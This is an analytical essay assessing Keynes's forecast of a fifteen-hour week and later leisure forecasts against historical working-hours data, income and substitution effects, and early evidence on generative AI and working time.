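In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes began with the four thousand years before 1700, during which he thought the standard of life in the civilised centres of the world had at best doubled and had shown no lasting progress. He blamed a lack of important inventions and a failure to accumulate capital. Both had since changed, and he used an example to show the power of compound interest. In 1580, Queen Elizabeth invested in overseas trade about £40,000 left over from her share of the treasure that Francis Drake stole from Spain. Keynes calculated that this sum, growing at 3¼ percent a year, would have reached £4 billion by his own day, about the value of Britain's foreign investments. In fact, £40,000 grows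 to only £2.9 billion in 350 years at that rate, and reaching £4 billion requires about 3.34 percent. The error hardly matters to his argument, but it shows how sensitive long forecasts are to small changes in the growth rate.

Keynes supposed that the world's capital might grow by 2 percent a year over the coming century, which would multiply it about sevenfold, and he thought it safe to say that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 percent a year. He did not explain how he combined these rates to get his fourfold to eightfold rise. A modern economist might give capital a weight of about a third, roughly the share of income that has traditionally gone to its owners. With a fixed population, the two rates together would raise output per person a little more than fivefold, which is within his range. Ohanian (2008), in *Back to the Future with Keynes*, finds the reasoning behind this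 part of the forecast remarkably close to modern growth theory, most of which did not yet exist.

A fourfold rise in a century requires growth of 1.4 percent a year, and an eightfold rise requires 2.1 percent. Neither guess was extravagant, and much of the world has grown faster than both rates. In a chapter of the book edited by Pecchi and Piga, the economist Fabrizio Zilibotti calculates that output per person grew by 2.9 percent a year between 1950 and 2000, averaged over up to 127 countries and weighted by population. At that rate, output per person would rise seventeenfold in a century.

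Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He considered this a temporary phase. If people always find new uses for labour in the end, the unemployment will be temporary, as he said, but working hours may never fall very far. His forecast of a fifteen-hour week depended on people no longer looking for new uses for labour because they no longer wanted the products.

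### Absolute and relative needs

Keynes divided needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of others may be, and they feel relative needs only because meeting them "lifts us above" other people. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people might satisfy their absolute needs "much sooner perhaps than we are all of us aware of". He therefore concluded that mankind might solve its economic problem, or at least come within sight of solving it, within a hundred years.

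The weakest part of the essay is its treatment of relative needs. Keynes had just conceded that these may have no limit, but he then carried on as though only absolute needs mattered. Pecchi and Piga make the same complaint. If people in a country eight times as rich still want to be ahead of each other, they may work as hard as before. Keynes could have argued that relative needs account for little of what people buy, but he cited no evidence of their share.

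Keynes's treatment of absolute needs has a different fault, which is circularity. He called these needs satisfied when we "prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic purposes". Predicting that people will satisfy their absolute needs therefore already includes predicting that they will turn away from work and getting richer, so it cannot be a reason to expect this. A definition based on food, warmth and health would have avoided the circularity, but he would then have had to explain why well-fed and healthy people would not work for anything else.

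Keynes's phrase "the economic problem" has a similar ambiguity. He explained it as the struggle for subsistence, which had always been the most pressing problem of the human race. A country can end that struggle for nearly everyone while most of its people still work full time for better houses and holidays abroad. Ending the struggle makes a short working week possible, but people also have to choose it, and Keynes mostly assumed they would.

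Keynes had in mind a weaker kind of satisfaction than Ramsey's Bliss, the point at which people gain nothing from having more. His satisfied people might still enjoy a better car, but not enough to give up an afternoon for it. This makes his forecast easier to believe than one based on complete satiation, but the forecast then depends on how people weigh goods against free time as their pay rises, which he did not examine. Ohanian concludes that Keynes mistakenly expected the demand for leisure to rise with income much faster than the demand for consumption.

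### The fifteen-hour week

Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour week because he thought people would struggle to fill their free time. He dreaded the effect of leisure on ordinary people, whose habits and instincts had evolved for the struggle to survive. He wrote that well-to-do wives in England and America no longer had to cook and clean but could find nothing better to do. He saw the idle rich as an early test of how everyone else would live, and thought most of them had "failed disastrously". He therefore expected people to want some work for many ages to come, and thought they should share what remained as widely as possible. He suggested that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might long postpone the problem of what to do with so much leisure.

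Fifteen hours was Keynes's estimate of how much work people would want. He did not calculate how many hours it would take to produce a standard of living eight times as high. It is also unclear whether his predicted four- to eightfold rise assumed the shorter week or the working hours of his own day.

The difference is large. Crafts puts the average British working week in 1931 at 48.1 hours, which I round to 48 below.

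 The table assumes that the same share of the population is at work in both years.

| | Fourfold rise | Eightfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth over a century | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Rise in output per hour needed if the week also falls from 48 hours to 15 | 12.8 times | 25.6 times |
| Yearly growth in output per hour needed | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Rise in output per person if only output per hour rises fourfold or eightfold, and the week falls to 15 hours | 1.25 times | 2.5 times |

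If Keynes meant people to have both the eightfold standard of life and the fifteen-hour week, output per hour would have to rise nearly 26-fold, or 3.3 percent a year for a century. This is much faster than the growth rates he mentioned for the economy as a whole. He did think that within his own lifetime people might be able to do all the work of farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the effort. If that took forty years, output per hour in those industries would grow by about 3.5 percent a year. But many people worked in shops, schools, offices and other people's houses, and he made no similar prediction for them.

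If Keynes meant the more modest version, people on a fifteen-hour week would be at most two and a half times as well off as in 1930, or about half the average British standard of living in 2011. At any given hourly wage, someone who goes from 48 hours to 15 gives up more than two-thirds of what he could have earned. This makes Keynes's claim about needs harder to believe, because people would have to be content with much less than an eightfold rise.

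The assumption about the share of people at work matters less. If that share rose by a third, for example because more women took paid jobs, output per hour in the most demanding version would have to rise 19-fold, or about 3 percent a year, instead of 26-fold. Keynes probably did not have such a rise in mind, since, as Crafts points out, he was clearly writing about men's work.

Past trends made a large fall in hours reasonable to expect in 1930, though fifteen hours a week was a bold guess. Pecchi and Piga report that the average worker in both Europe and the United States worked nearly 30 percent fewer hours a year in 1930 than in 1870. Another century at that pace would have reduced a 48-hour week to about 26 hours. The fall had been steepest after 1900, so a forecaster who looked only at recent decades would have expected an even shorter week.

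### Morals and the "purposive" man

Ramsey's savers eventually stop saving even though their preferences stay the same. With an unchanged scale of enjoyment, a family saves £300 out of £500 but nothing once it can spend £5,000. Keynes, by contrast, expected people's values to change. He thought that once accumulation was no longer of much social importance, people would stop treating avarice as a virtue. They would regard the love of money as a possession, though not as a means to enjoying life, as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He thought they could also discard customs that had helped capital to grow but distributed wealth and rewards unjustly.

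Keynes had a reason for thinking that such customs mattered. Bibow's own *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* connects this passage with a book Keynes wrote in 1919, which argued that inequality had made Europe's great accumulation of capital possible. Much of the new income of the nineteenth century had gone to rich people who preferred investing to spending. A society that no longer needed more capital could share its income more equally, and it would probably save less as a result. Accumulation could plausibly end this way even if the rich still wanted to continue it, but they would have to lose the political argument over how income is shared.

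Keynes warned that for at least another hundred years people must pretend that "fair is foul and foul is fair", because only avarice, usury and precaution could lead them out of economic necessity. People would have to spend a century cultivating habits that he then expected them to drop. He offered little evidence that moral codes change when they stop being useful, and those who had done best under the old code would have the most to lose from the change.

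Keynes thought the habit of accumulating came from what he called "purposiveness", a greater concern with the remote results of one's actions than with their quality or their immediate effects. The purposive man does not love his cat, only the cat's kittens, and in truth only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. He never eats his jam today. Keynes believed that such a man was seeking a false kind of immortality by pushing his interest in his own acts further and further into the future. The tailor who lets his bill double every year is Keynes's example. (An antisemitic remark about compound interest follows the story, which Bibow calls regrettable and flawed.)

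The purposive man treats accumulation as an end in itself, which makes him different from someone who is only very patient. Ramsey's savers do not discount the future at all, yet they spend £200 in the first year and more in every later year, because they save in order to enjoy the results. By Ramsey's rule, the tailor should take some of his money at once, however generous the professor's terms. Patience alone would make the purposive man delay consumption without giving it up entirely. Because he values accumulation for its own sake, he has no reason to stop when his needs are satisfied or the return is low.

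Keynes expected many people to go on pursuing wealth, but thought everyone else could simply stop applauding them. That leaves open what they might do with their money. His calculation about Drake's treasure assumed that its owners spent half the income and reinvested the other half, and the treasure still grew many thousandfold. He did not consider what a few families could own after a century or two of reinvesting at that rate among neighbours who had stopped.

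Keynes also gave people who had everything they wanted a reason to keep working and investing. He wrote that it would remain reasonable to be "economically purposive for others" after it had ceased to be reasonable for oneself. His forecast covered only the progressive countries, and Pecchi and Piga quote an estimate from Joseph Stiglitz that about half the world still lived on less than two dollars a day in the early 2000s. Anyone who took this duty to others seriously would have had good reason to keep accumulating long after his own needs were met.

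### The four conditions

Near the end of the essay, Keynes named four things that would govern how fast people reached economic bliss. They were the power to control population, the determination to avoid wars and civil conflict, the willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and the rate of accumulation, which depends on the gap between production and consumption. He thought the last would "easily look after itself, given the first three".

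Population and war clearly belong on Keynes's list, since a growing population needs more houses and machines just to stay as well equipped as before, and a war can destroy both. The condition about science is vague because Keynes did not say which matters he wanted left to science or who was interfering with them. All four conditions affect how quickly an economy reaches abundance, but none would make people want to stop pursuing growth once it did.

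Keynes's confidence about saving is hard to reconcile with the rule he had helped to prove. If a country's capital is worth four years of its income, it has to save 8 percent of its income for that capital to grow by 2 percent a year. The family in Ramsey's example saves 60 percent. Keynes may have been content with a slower approach to abundance than Ramsey's ethics required, and by 1936, when he forecast that capital could become abundant, he no longer trusted saving and investment to balance without help from the government. Saving too little would only delay the age of leisure. People who kept saving out of habit after they had enough might never take the leisure, and Keynes had only the change in morals to rely on to prevent that.

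## Forecasts of leisure against measured working hours

Many writers after Keynes expected working hours to fall a long way, but few said how far or how soon. Veal (2009), in *The Elusive Leisure Society*, surveyed several dozen books and essays on the subject from the 1920s onwards. Nearly all the writers thought hours would keep falling, and many dreaded it, but Veal found only a few projections.

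### Forecasts after Keynes

In *In praise of idleness* (1932), an essay for Harper's magazine, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that if ordinary wage-earners worked four hours a day, there would be enough for everybody and no unemployment. He cited the First World War, when the Allies moved huge numbers of people out of ordinary production to fight, make munitions or staff government offices, yet their unskilled workers, he wrote, lived better than before or since. He dismissed the objection that the Allies had lived on borrowed money, because nobody can eat a loaf that does not yet exist. But a country can consume goods borrowed from abroad, and it can put off replacing worn-out machines and houses for a few years. Wartime living standards therefore exaggerated what a small workforce could produce indefinitely.

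Russell gave no date for the short working day, and he did not expect it to arrive by itself. In his example, an invention lets pin-makers produce twice as many pins as the world needs. In a sensible world they would all work half as long, but in the actual one half of them lose their jobs and the rest work as long as before. He thought industry could already provide "the necessities and elementary comforts of life" with a short working day.

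In *Les 40 000 heures* (1965), the French economist Jean Fourastié forecast a working life of about 40,000 hours. Worms (1979), in *La réduction de la durée hebdomadaire du travail*, quotes the figures behind it. A man would work 30 hours a week for 33 years, with twelve weeks of leave a year, for a total of 39,600 hours. The quoted passage doesn't say when this would happen. Fourastié put the working life of his own day at about 115,000 hours, assuming a 48-hour week for 50 years with four weeks of leave a year.

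In *The Year 2000* (1967), the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener estimated that the average American with a more or less full-time job worked 2,000 hours a year. If postwar trends continued, this would drop to between 1,700 and 1,900 hours by 2000. But they thought it probable that Americans would start taking more of their rising productivity as leisure, in which case hours could fall "substantially below 1,500" and possibly below 1,000. Veal points out that they gave no reason for calling this shift probable, and that they had just observed how little of the postwar gain in productivity had gone into leisure.

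Kahn and Wiener also sketched a leisure-oriented society in which people worked 1,100 hours a year, spread over 147 days of seven and a half hours, and had 218 days off. According to Andrioni (2019), in *O futuro entre o lazer e a alienação*, about half of the workforce would keep these normal hours and a fifth would work longer, while 20 to 30 percent of people would work only occasionally, to pay for their hobbies.

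In Britain, Michael Dower predicted in 1965 that the basic industrial week would fall to 30 hours by 2000. In 1967, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that the average week in American industry had hardly changed in thirty years, although real weekly earnings had nearly doubled. He concluded that people would work longer as their incomes rose.

### Per worker, per adult and per lifetime

Whether working hours have fallen depends on whether they are averaged over workers or over all adults. In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 60 have jobs and work 50 hours a week, for a total of 3,000 hours, or 30 per adult. Two generations later, 75 of the 100 adults have jobs and work 40 hours a week. Hours per worker have fallen by a fifth, but hours per adult are still 30 because more adults have jobs.

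Neither figure measures leisure. If the fifteen extra workers are women who used to cook and clean all day, somebody still has to do that work, which economists call home production. The town's free time may have risen or fallen, depending on how long the housework now takes and who does it.

Suppose the townspeople also start living ten years longer and spend those years in retirement. Hours per worker stay the same, but hours per adult fall because a larger share of adults are retired. Free time over a lifetime rises by tens of thousands of hours.

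Keynes, Dower, and Kahn and Wiener predicted the working hours of people with jobs, while Fourastié predicted the hours worked over a lifetime. Hours per adult instead show how much labour an economy still uses, and so how much of its rising productivity has gone into producing more.

### The long decline and its exceptions

In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2016) found that yearly hours per head in 25 countries fell by an average of 0.46 percent a year from 1870 to 1998. At that pace, hours would halve in 150 years, and a 48-hour week would take about 250 years to shrink to 15 hours. Boppart and Krusell therefore consider Keynes right that hours would fall but wildly wrong about how much. Their earliest figures are extrapolations for every country except Britain, so the first few decades are uncertain. They describe the historical data in Huberman and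 Minns (2007) as similar.

The decline continued after people became rich. In the same 25 countries, hours per head fell by 0.40 percent a year between 1950 and 1998. The United States and Canada were exceptions. Americans aged 15 to 64 worked about as many hours per head in 2013 as in 1950, because many more of them had jobs. The average American workweek outside farming still shrank by about 0.2 percent a year from 1970 to 2015. Economists who built their models on postwar American data came to treat constant hours as normal, which Boppart and Krusell think was a mistake.

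A longer American series, by Ramey and Francis, also shows working hours falling. Boppart and Krusell calculate that average hours among everyone aged 14 and over fell by 0.29 percent a year between 1900 and 2005, or about a quarter in all. Only the years from 1980 to 2000 appear to depart from this trend. Extra schooling took up less than two hours a week of the time freed, and changes in the population's age made little difference.

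Gethin and Saez (2026) seem to contradict all this in *How Much Does the World Work?*, where they call the idea that people work less as the world grows richer "entirely wrong". They find that Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, worked about 30 hours a week on average in 1900 and work about the same now. They report similar stability in western Europe, Latin America and many other places. Men's hours fell as countries developed, but more women took paid jobs, and in many regions these changes cancelled out.

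Both findings can be true, because they cover different age groups. If American hours fell by a quarter among everyone over 14 but hardly changed among those aged 20 to 59, most of the fall must have come from teenagers and older people. Gethin and Saez find that the young and the old work much less in richer countries, and they attribute this to schools and public pensions. They are right that growth has not reduced the total paid work people do in the middle of life, but "entirely wrong" is too harsh a verdict on the general idea, because a retired man of seventy whose grandfather was still working at that age has gained a good deal of leisure.

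*Global Working Hours* (2025), the research paper behind the article, uses labour force surveys from 160 countries with 97 percent of the world's population. About 59 percent of adults have jobs, and they work an average of 43 hours a week, which comes to 25 hours per adult. The average working week is longest in middle-income countries such as India and Pakistan, where it exceeds 45 hours. Hours per adult are low in France, South Africa and Afghanistan, and high in Madagascar and China. Low hours are not always evidence for the forecast, since in South Africa they are due more to very high unemployment than to contentment.

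The longest series starts in 1800. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the average worker worldwide worked about 3,200 hours a year then, or more than 60 a week, and about 2,100 in 2025. Hours per person of working age fell from 2,100 to 1,300 over the same period. Most of the reduction happened between 1860 and 1980. Estimates for 1800 are bound to be rough, but the decline is hardly in doubt.

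Over the same period, output per hour rose about 24-fold. Andreescu and colleagues conclude that people took 35 to 40 percent of this gain as leisure. This is correct in the sense that output per head rose 15-fold, more than a third less than if hours had not changed, but it makes the demand for leisure sound stronger than it was. The same researchers estimate that a 1 percent rise in productivity went with a fall in hours of only 0.15 percent, and nearly all the rest became extra output. If hours kept responding at that rate, productivity would have to rise more than 2,000-fold to turn a 48-hour week into a 15-hour one. Even at the top of their range of estimates, 0.18 percent, it would have to rise more than 600-fold. Projections over such a distance are unreliable, but these show roughly how far Keynes's forecast was from the behaviour of the past two centuries.

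### A British lifetime

Crafts tested Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week against British men's hours in two ways. For the weekly test, he allowed eight hours a day for sleep, which leaves 112 waking hours a week. In 1931 men worked an average of 48.1 hours a week, with holidays spread over the year, and so had 63.9 hours free. A fifteen-hour week would have raised their free time by 52 percent, to 97 hours, but by 2011 it had risen by 20 percent, to 76.6 hours.

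For the lifetime test, he estimated how long a man of 20 could expect to be retired. For every age from 50 to 89, he took the chance that the man would live that long, still be working and then retire, and multiplied it by the man's remaining life expectancy. He then added up the results. The rest of the calculation uses 5,844 waking hours for each year of life.

| For a man aged 20 | 1931 | 2011 |
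|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life remaining | 47.1 | 59.4 |
| Expected years of retirement | 4.7 | 16.4 |
| Expected years of work | 42.4 | 43.0 |
| Hours of paid work per year | 2,500 | 1,840 |
| Lifetime hours of paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 |
| Lifetime waking hours outside paid work | 169,152 | 267,959 |

Time outside paid work rose by 58 percent, or nearly 99,000 hours. Retirement accounted for 69 percent of the increase. More than half of the rest came from holidays, which lengthened from 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8.

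Most of the gain comes from living longer. The extra 12.3 years of life contain about 72,000 waking hours, while the fall in lifetime paid work added only 27,000. But men could have worked through many of those extra years. Instead, they still worked for about 43 years and took the whole increase in life expectancy as retirement. If they had spent the same share of their waking lives in paid work as in 1931, they would have worked about 134,000 hours instead of 79,000.

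Keynes did not forecast lifetime leisure, so Crafts constructed a forecast for him. Crafts assumed that men would work 780 hours a year, that they would all retire at 65, and that life expectancy would stop improving at its 1961 level, roughly as demographers in the 1930s expected. Under these assumptions, time outside paid work rises by 53 percent, less than the 58 percent that men actually gained. Crafts concludes that the outcome exceeded anything Keynes might have predicted.

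Measuring leisure over a lifetime is generous to the forecast. Men exceed the forecast because they live about nine years longer than the assumptions allow, but they still do more than twice the 35,000 hours of lifetime paid work that Keynes's week would imply. Crafts's lifetime figures are useful for finding out how much free time a British man has, but much less useful for judging whether people who became richer chose to work as little as Keynes thought they would.

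Crafts also separated leisure from home production, which required more guesswork. British time diaries, records of how people spend their day, only go back to the 1970s, so nobody knows how much housework men did in 1931. Crafts assumed they did half as much as in 1971, because American men's housework had roughly doubled between 1930 and 1970. On that assumption, lifetime leisure rose by 42 percent, from 156,969 hours to 223,463. The rise is 37 percent if men in 1931 did a quarter as much housework as in 1971, and 48 percent if they did three-quarters as much. All three figures are below the 55 to 59 percent that he thinks Keynes would have expected for leisure alone.

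The main figures also rest on an assumption that probably matters more, which is that a man who was 20 in 1931 would face that year's death rates and retirement habits for the rest of his life. Both changed as he aged. When Crafts followed the actual generation, its expected retirement was 9.8 years rather than 4.7, and the gain by 2011 was 8 years rather than nearly 12. The 58 percent rise therefore compares what men of 20 could have expected from the conditions of their day, and it overstates how much more free time the later generation will get than the earlier one got.

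### Housework, sleep and education

All the lifetime figures are for men, and part of the time men gained outside paid work went into housework that women used to do. In the American figures that Crafts borrowed, men aged 25 to 54 averaged 44.7 hours of paid work and 5.8 hours of home production a week in 1930, while women averaged 10.1 and 45.9. By 1970 men averaged 40.1 and 12.0, and women 15.7 and 39.1. After forty years of growth, the combined total for a man and a woman had barely changed, from 106.5 hours a week to 106.9.

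British diaries show a similar pattern for men aged 20 to 59. Between 1974 and 2014, their paid work fell by 24 minutes a day, but their home production rose by 36 minutes and their sleep by 37. Their free time fell by 35 minutes. The 2014 averages add up to 24 hours and 16 minutes, so none of these figures is exact. The extra sleep is also a problem for the lifetime estimates, which assume eight hours a night in every period.

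According to the diaries, highly educated British men did 36 minutes less paid work a day than men with little education in 1974, but 13 minutes more in 2014. The hours of the less educated had fallen by 38 minutes a day, while those of the highly educated had risen by 12. Keynes had looked to the well-off for an early view of how a leisured society would live, but the highly educated, who were the men most likely to be well paid, were working longer than before.

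The reversal applies only to paid work. In 2014, highly educated men still had 36 more minutes of free time a day than less educated men, because they did less housework and other unpaid work. They also live longer. Crafts estimates that a man of 20 with a degree can expect 5.5 more years of retirement than a man with no qualifications, and about 40,000 more hours of leisure over his life, even though he will do more paid work.

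### What AI has done to hours so far

Gethin and Saez name "AI enthusiasts" as the latest group to expect technology to shorten working hours. The first measured effects of AI on hours are small and differ in direction.

Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a study for the Bank of Korea. About 37 percent had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and these users reported that it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, the saving was 1.4 percent, or a little over half an hour. About half of the users reported no real change, while a minority saved more than 20 percent and a few said that their tasks now took longer.

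Suh and Oh also asked users how much more they produced than before, and found almost no correlation (0.008) between time saved and increased output. They infer that workers mostly kept the saved time as leisure on the job. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. People find it hard to remember how long a task used to take, and errors in both answers would push the correlation towards zero even if workers who saved more time had raised their output more. Even if Suh and Oh are right, leisure on the job is not what Keynes had in mind. They left breaks and idle time out of working hours, so a clerk who finishes a report early and reads the news at his desk counts as working less, although he goes home at the same time.

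In *AI and the Extended Workday*, by contrast, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) found from American time diaries for 2004 to 2023 that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Emory Business' *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025), an article from the business school where Jiang teaches, puts the difference at 3.5 hours a week for someone who moves into a highly exposed job.

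The 3.5 hours is weak evidence that using AI lengthens the working week. Exposure is a property of the occupation, so a worker in an exposed job may not use AI. The diaries also end about a year after the release of ChatGPT, so most describe a time when few people had such tools. Someone who moves into a highly exposed job may also be moving into a more demanding career, where they would have worked longer hours anyway.

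The two results do not strictly conflict, since a worker can finish each report faster and still have a longer day because her employer asks for more reports. Both results are early and cannot rule out large effects later, and AI systems have become much more capable since the Korean survey. So far, neither study shows any sign of a general move to a shorter working week.

### How the forecasts did

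Keynes's fifteen-hour week will not be normal by 2030. To reach it, British men would have had to cut their working year from 2,500 hours to 780. By 2011, four-fifths of the way through the hundred years his forecast covered, they had made 38 percent of that reduction. If Keynes meant only that hours would fall a great deal as people became richer, his forecast has been more accurate, at least for people with jobs.

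Russell set no date for the four-hour day, so the fair test is whether four hours a day would be enough, and by now it clearly would be. With five working days a week and six weeks off, a four-hour day comes to 920 hours a year, half of what British men worked in 2011. British output per person had risen about fivefold by then, so even if halving everyone's hours also halved output, people would have been two and a half times as well off as when Russell wrote. His claim that industry could support a four-hour day has become easier to defend with every decade, but people have mostly used the extra capacity for things other than shorter hours.

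Fourastié was much too optimistic, though less so than Keynes. Coquet (2025), in *Temps de travail au fil des générations*, calculated that French people born in 1955 worked an average of 67,700 hours over their careers, and those born in 1965 about 65,300. Coquet expects the total to fall by roughly another 4,000 hours for later generations, to about 61,000, which is still about 50% more than the 40,000 Fourastié forecast.

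Measured from Fourastié's starting point of 115,000 hours, the French have come about two-thirds of the way to his forecast. This overstates the fall in working hours, because Coquet counted only statutory hours, while Fourastié's starting point assumed a 48-hour week. That week must have included overtime, since the legal week in 1965 was 40 hours. Fourastié was furthest off about holidays, expecting twelve weeks where statutory leave is now five. The legal week is now 35 hours against his 30, and careers average about 39 years against his 33.

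Dower's forecast of a 30-hour week was also wrong. British men worked an average of 1,917 hours in 2001, or 37 hours a week even when averaged over all 52 weeks, including holidays. Dower predicted the basic week in industry, before overtime, but that difference can hardly explain a gap this large.

Kahn and Wiener were right when they extended the trend to get 1,700 to 1,900 working hours a year, but the drop below 1,500 that they called probable did not happen. If a full-time worker's 2,000 hours had shrunk at the rate Boppart and Krusell measured for American workers after 1970, they would have reached about 1,870 by 2000. Fortune's *The Leisure Revolution That Never Came* (2014) gives a similarly slow decline for the average American, from about 1,800 hours in 1972 to 1,700 in 2011.

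Veal excuses the forecasters on the grounds that productivity grew more slowly than they seem to have assumed. Growth of 3 percent a year, their apparent assumption, would have raised output per hour by about 150 percent by 2000, but the actual rise was about 85 percent. Even so, faster growth would probably not have made the forecast accurate. If hours respond to productivity as Andreescu and colleagues estimate, a 150 percent rise would have cut annual hours from 2,000 to about 1,740.

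Galbraith was right that the leisure society was not coming. He also expected longer hours, but the average American worker's week kept shrinking slowly after he wrote. His prediction of longer hours fits highly educated British men quite well, since their paid work increased between 1974 and 2014.

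## Why higher pay bought only some leisure

Higher pay gives people one reason to work less and another to work more. The British economist Lionel Robbins explained both in 1930, the year Keynes published his forecast. In a chapter for the book edited by Pecchi and Piga, the economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo say they think Keynes considered only the reason to work less.

### A worker whose pay doubles

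Suppose a woman works 40 hours a week at £15 an hour and spends the £600 she earns. If her pay doubles to £30 an hour, she can work 20 hours and still spend £600, work 40 hours and spend £1,200, or choose something in between.

Economists divide her response into two parts. Suppose first that her employer doubles her hourly pay but charges her £600 a week for having the job. If she works 40 hours, she still has £600 to spend, so she can live exactly as before. But an hour off now costs her £30 instead of £15, so she may decide to work 44 hours. The four extra hours are the substitution effect. Then the employer drops the charge. She is £600 a week richer at the same hourly pay, and she uses some of the money to cut her week from 44 hours to 34. Those ten hours are the income effect. Overall, she works six hours less than before her rise and spends £1,020 a week, so she has taken some of the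 gain as leisure and most of it as goods.

If the two effects were equally strong, she would work 40 hours however high her pay went. Keynes's forecast required the income effect to be much stronger than the other. The economist Richard Freeman, in another chapter of the same book, writes that until the later twentieth century most economists expected the income effect to be stronger, but the two turned out to be much closer in strength than they thought.

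Becker and Rayo suggest that the English gentlemen of Keynes's day misled him. These men lived on land and investments, so their wealth gave them a reason to take time off, and they lost no income by doing so. A surgeon with the same income loses a fee whenever he takes an afternoon off. Becker and Rayo also repeat a report that citizens of the Gulf states, who live mostly on oil revenue, work three or four hours a day, which is close to what Keynes predicted. The report is hearsay, but the reasoning that unearned income encourages leisure is sound. Pecchi and Piga mention an extreme case, an economy where robots do almost all the work and people can live only on income from the capital they own. Keynes's forecast would be much more likely to come true there, provided that most people owned some capital.

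### How strongly hours respond

Boppart and Krusell worked out what tastes people would need to have for hours to fall at a steady rate while output per hour grows at a steady rate. In their theory, if output per hour multiplies by γ, and hourly pay with it, then:

- hours multiply by γ^(−ν)
- consumption multiplies by γ^(1−ν)

The second line follows from the first because earnings are hourly pay times hours. ν (nu) measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. If ν is 0, the two effects cancel and hours never change. If ν is 1, people take the whole gain as free time and consume no more than before.

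The value of ν has to come from historical data. Hours worked per person of working age fell by about 0.45 percent a year after 1950 in the developed countries that Boppart and Krusell examined. If output per hour grows by 2 percent a year, this implies a ν of about 0.23, because 1.02^(−0.23) is roughly 0.9955. Boppart and Krusell use a slightly slower decline and get about 0.2. With a ν of 0.23, the woman whose pay doubled would cut her week from 40 hours to 34, as in the example.

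If output per hour rises eightfold from its 1930 level, then under the formula a 48-hour week falls to about 30 hours and consumption rises fivefold. With growth of 2 percent a year, the fifteen-hour week would arrive around 2190, when output per hour would be about 165 times its 1930 level. This is an illustration rather than a prediction, since growth and tastes could both change a great deal before then.

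Keynes's forecast requires a larger ν, but how much larger depends on what he meant by it.

| What a fifteen-hour week goes with | Rise in output per hour | ν needed | New week for a 40-hour worker whose pay doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold standard of living | 25.6 times | 0.36 | 31 hours |
| Fourfold standard of living | 12.8 times | 0.46 | 29 hours |
| Eightfold output per hour | 8 times | 0.56 | 27 hours |
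| Fourfold output per hour | 4 times | 0.84 | 22 hours |

The version of the forecast that assumes the largest rise in output per hour requires the weakest preference for leisure. If people produce almost 26 times as much in an hour, they can cut their hours drastically and still live much better than before, so a ν of 0.36 is enough. With the observed ν of 0.23, the same rise would bring the week down to 23 hours. If Keynes meant only that output per hour would rise eightfold, people would need to want leisure more than twice as strongly as the record suggests.

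### What the formula assumes

Boppart and Krusell assume that tastes never change, that one typical household can represent everyone, that pay keeps up with output per hour, and that people choose their own hours. Their theory covers how long people with jobs work but not how many people have jobs.

They also chose ν to match the past decline in hours, so the match is not evidence that the income effect caused the decline. Laws, unions or taxes could have produced the same trend. Boppart and Krusell reply that institutions must respond to what people want over such a long period, and that the decline is so steady across countries and periods that it must have a deep cause. That is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that people's wishes shape institutions more than employers or governments do.

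Comparisons between households and between countries provide some further support. Boppart and Krusell cite a study of American households by Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante whose estimates imply a ν of 0.184. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* (2019), Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues compared adults in the poorest third of countries, who average 29 hours of work a week, with those in the richest third, who average 19. In their model, hours differ because of income effects and taxes and benefits, and they attribute about 71 percent of the relationship between hours and national income to income effects. The figure is about 80 percent in a fuller version that includes people without jobs and people who live off small farms or family businesses.

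This result arises mainly because output per hour differs more than sixteenfold between the two groups of countries, while taxes as a share of output differ only about twofold. Bick and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent rise in pay reduces hours by about 1 percent. At that rate, a sixteenfold rise would cut hours from 29 to 22, which accounts for seven hours of the ten-hour gap. An eightfold rise would cut a 48-hour week only to 39, so people's taste for leisure may be weaker than a ν of 0.23 suggests.

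But Bick and colleagues also chose the strength of the income effect to fit the hours they observed, so their estimate includes the influence of anything else that rich countries have more of, such as pensions. That influence could be large. Gethin and Saez, writing for the IMF (2026), report that national income no longer predicts hours once they account for schooling and pension coverage. There could still be an income effect, because schools and pensions are expensive and may be how a country buys leisure as it gets richer. But the finding suggests that higher pay has less effect on hours in a country that provides neither.

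A different theory of tastes fits much of the past equally well but implies a very different future. Suppose people need a certain minimum of goods, and that in 1930 they spent 18 of their 48 weekly hours earning it. They would need nine hours for this once their pay had doubled and about two once it had risen eightfold. If they kept working the other 30 hours however much their pay rose, their weeks would compare with Boppart and Krusell's as follows.

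| Rise in hourly pay | Week with a constant ν of 0.23 | Week with a fixed minimum need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| 2 times | 41 hours | 39 hours |
| 4 times | 35 hours | 34.5 hours |
| 8 times | 30 hours | 32 hours |
| 64 times | 19 hours | 30 hours |

The two theories are hard to tell apart over the first eightfold rise in pay. After that, hours keep falling under one theory but almost stop falling under the fixed-minimum theory, so the fifteen-hour week may never arrive if the fixed-minimum theory is right. Boppart and Krusell doubt whether a minimum need could keep hours falling steadily for as long as they have, but they leave the question open.

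### Incentives and the pleasures of work

Freeman considers the United States the most striking counterexample to Keynes. When he wrote, it produced 30 to 40 percent more per head than France and Germany, but employed Americans worked 30 percent more hours a year. They typically had two weeks of holiday and left four days of it unused. Freeman attributes this to a strong substitution effect, which he thinks unequal pay strengthens. If working late improves someone's chance of promotion, an extra hour is worth more than the hourly wage, and the difference grows with the size of the pay rise that promotion brings.

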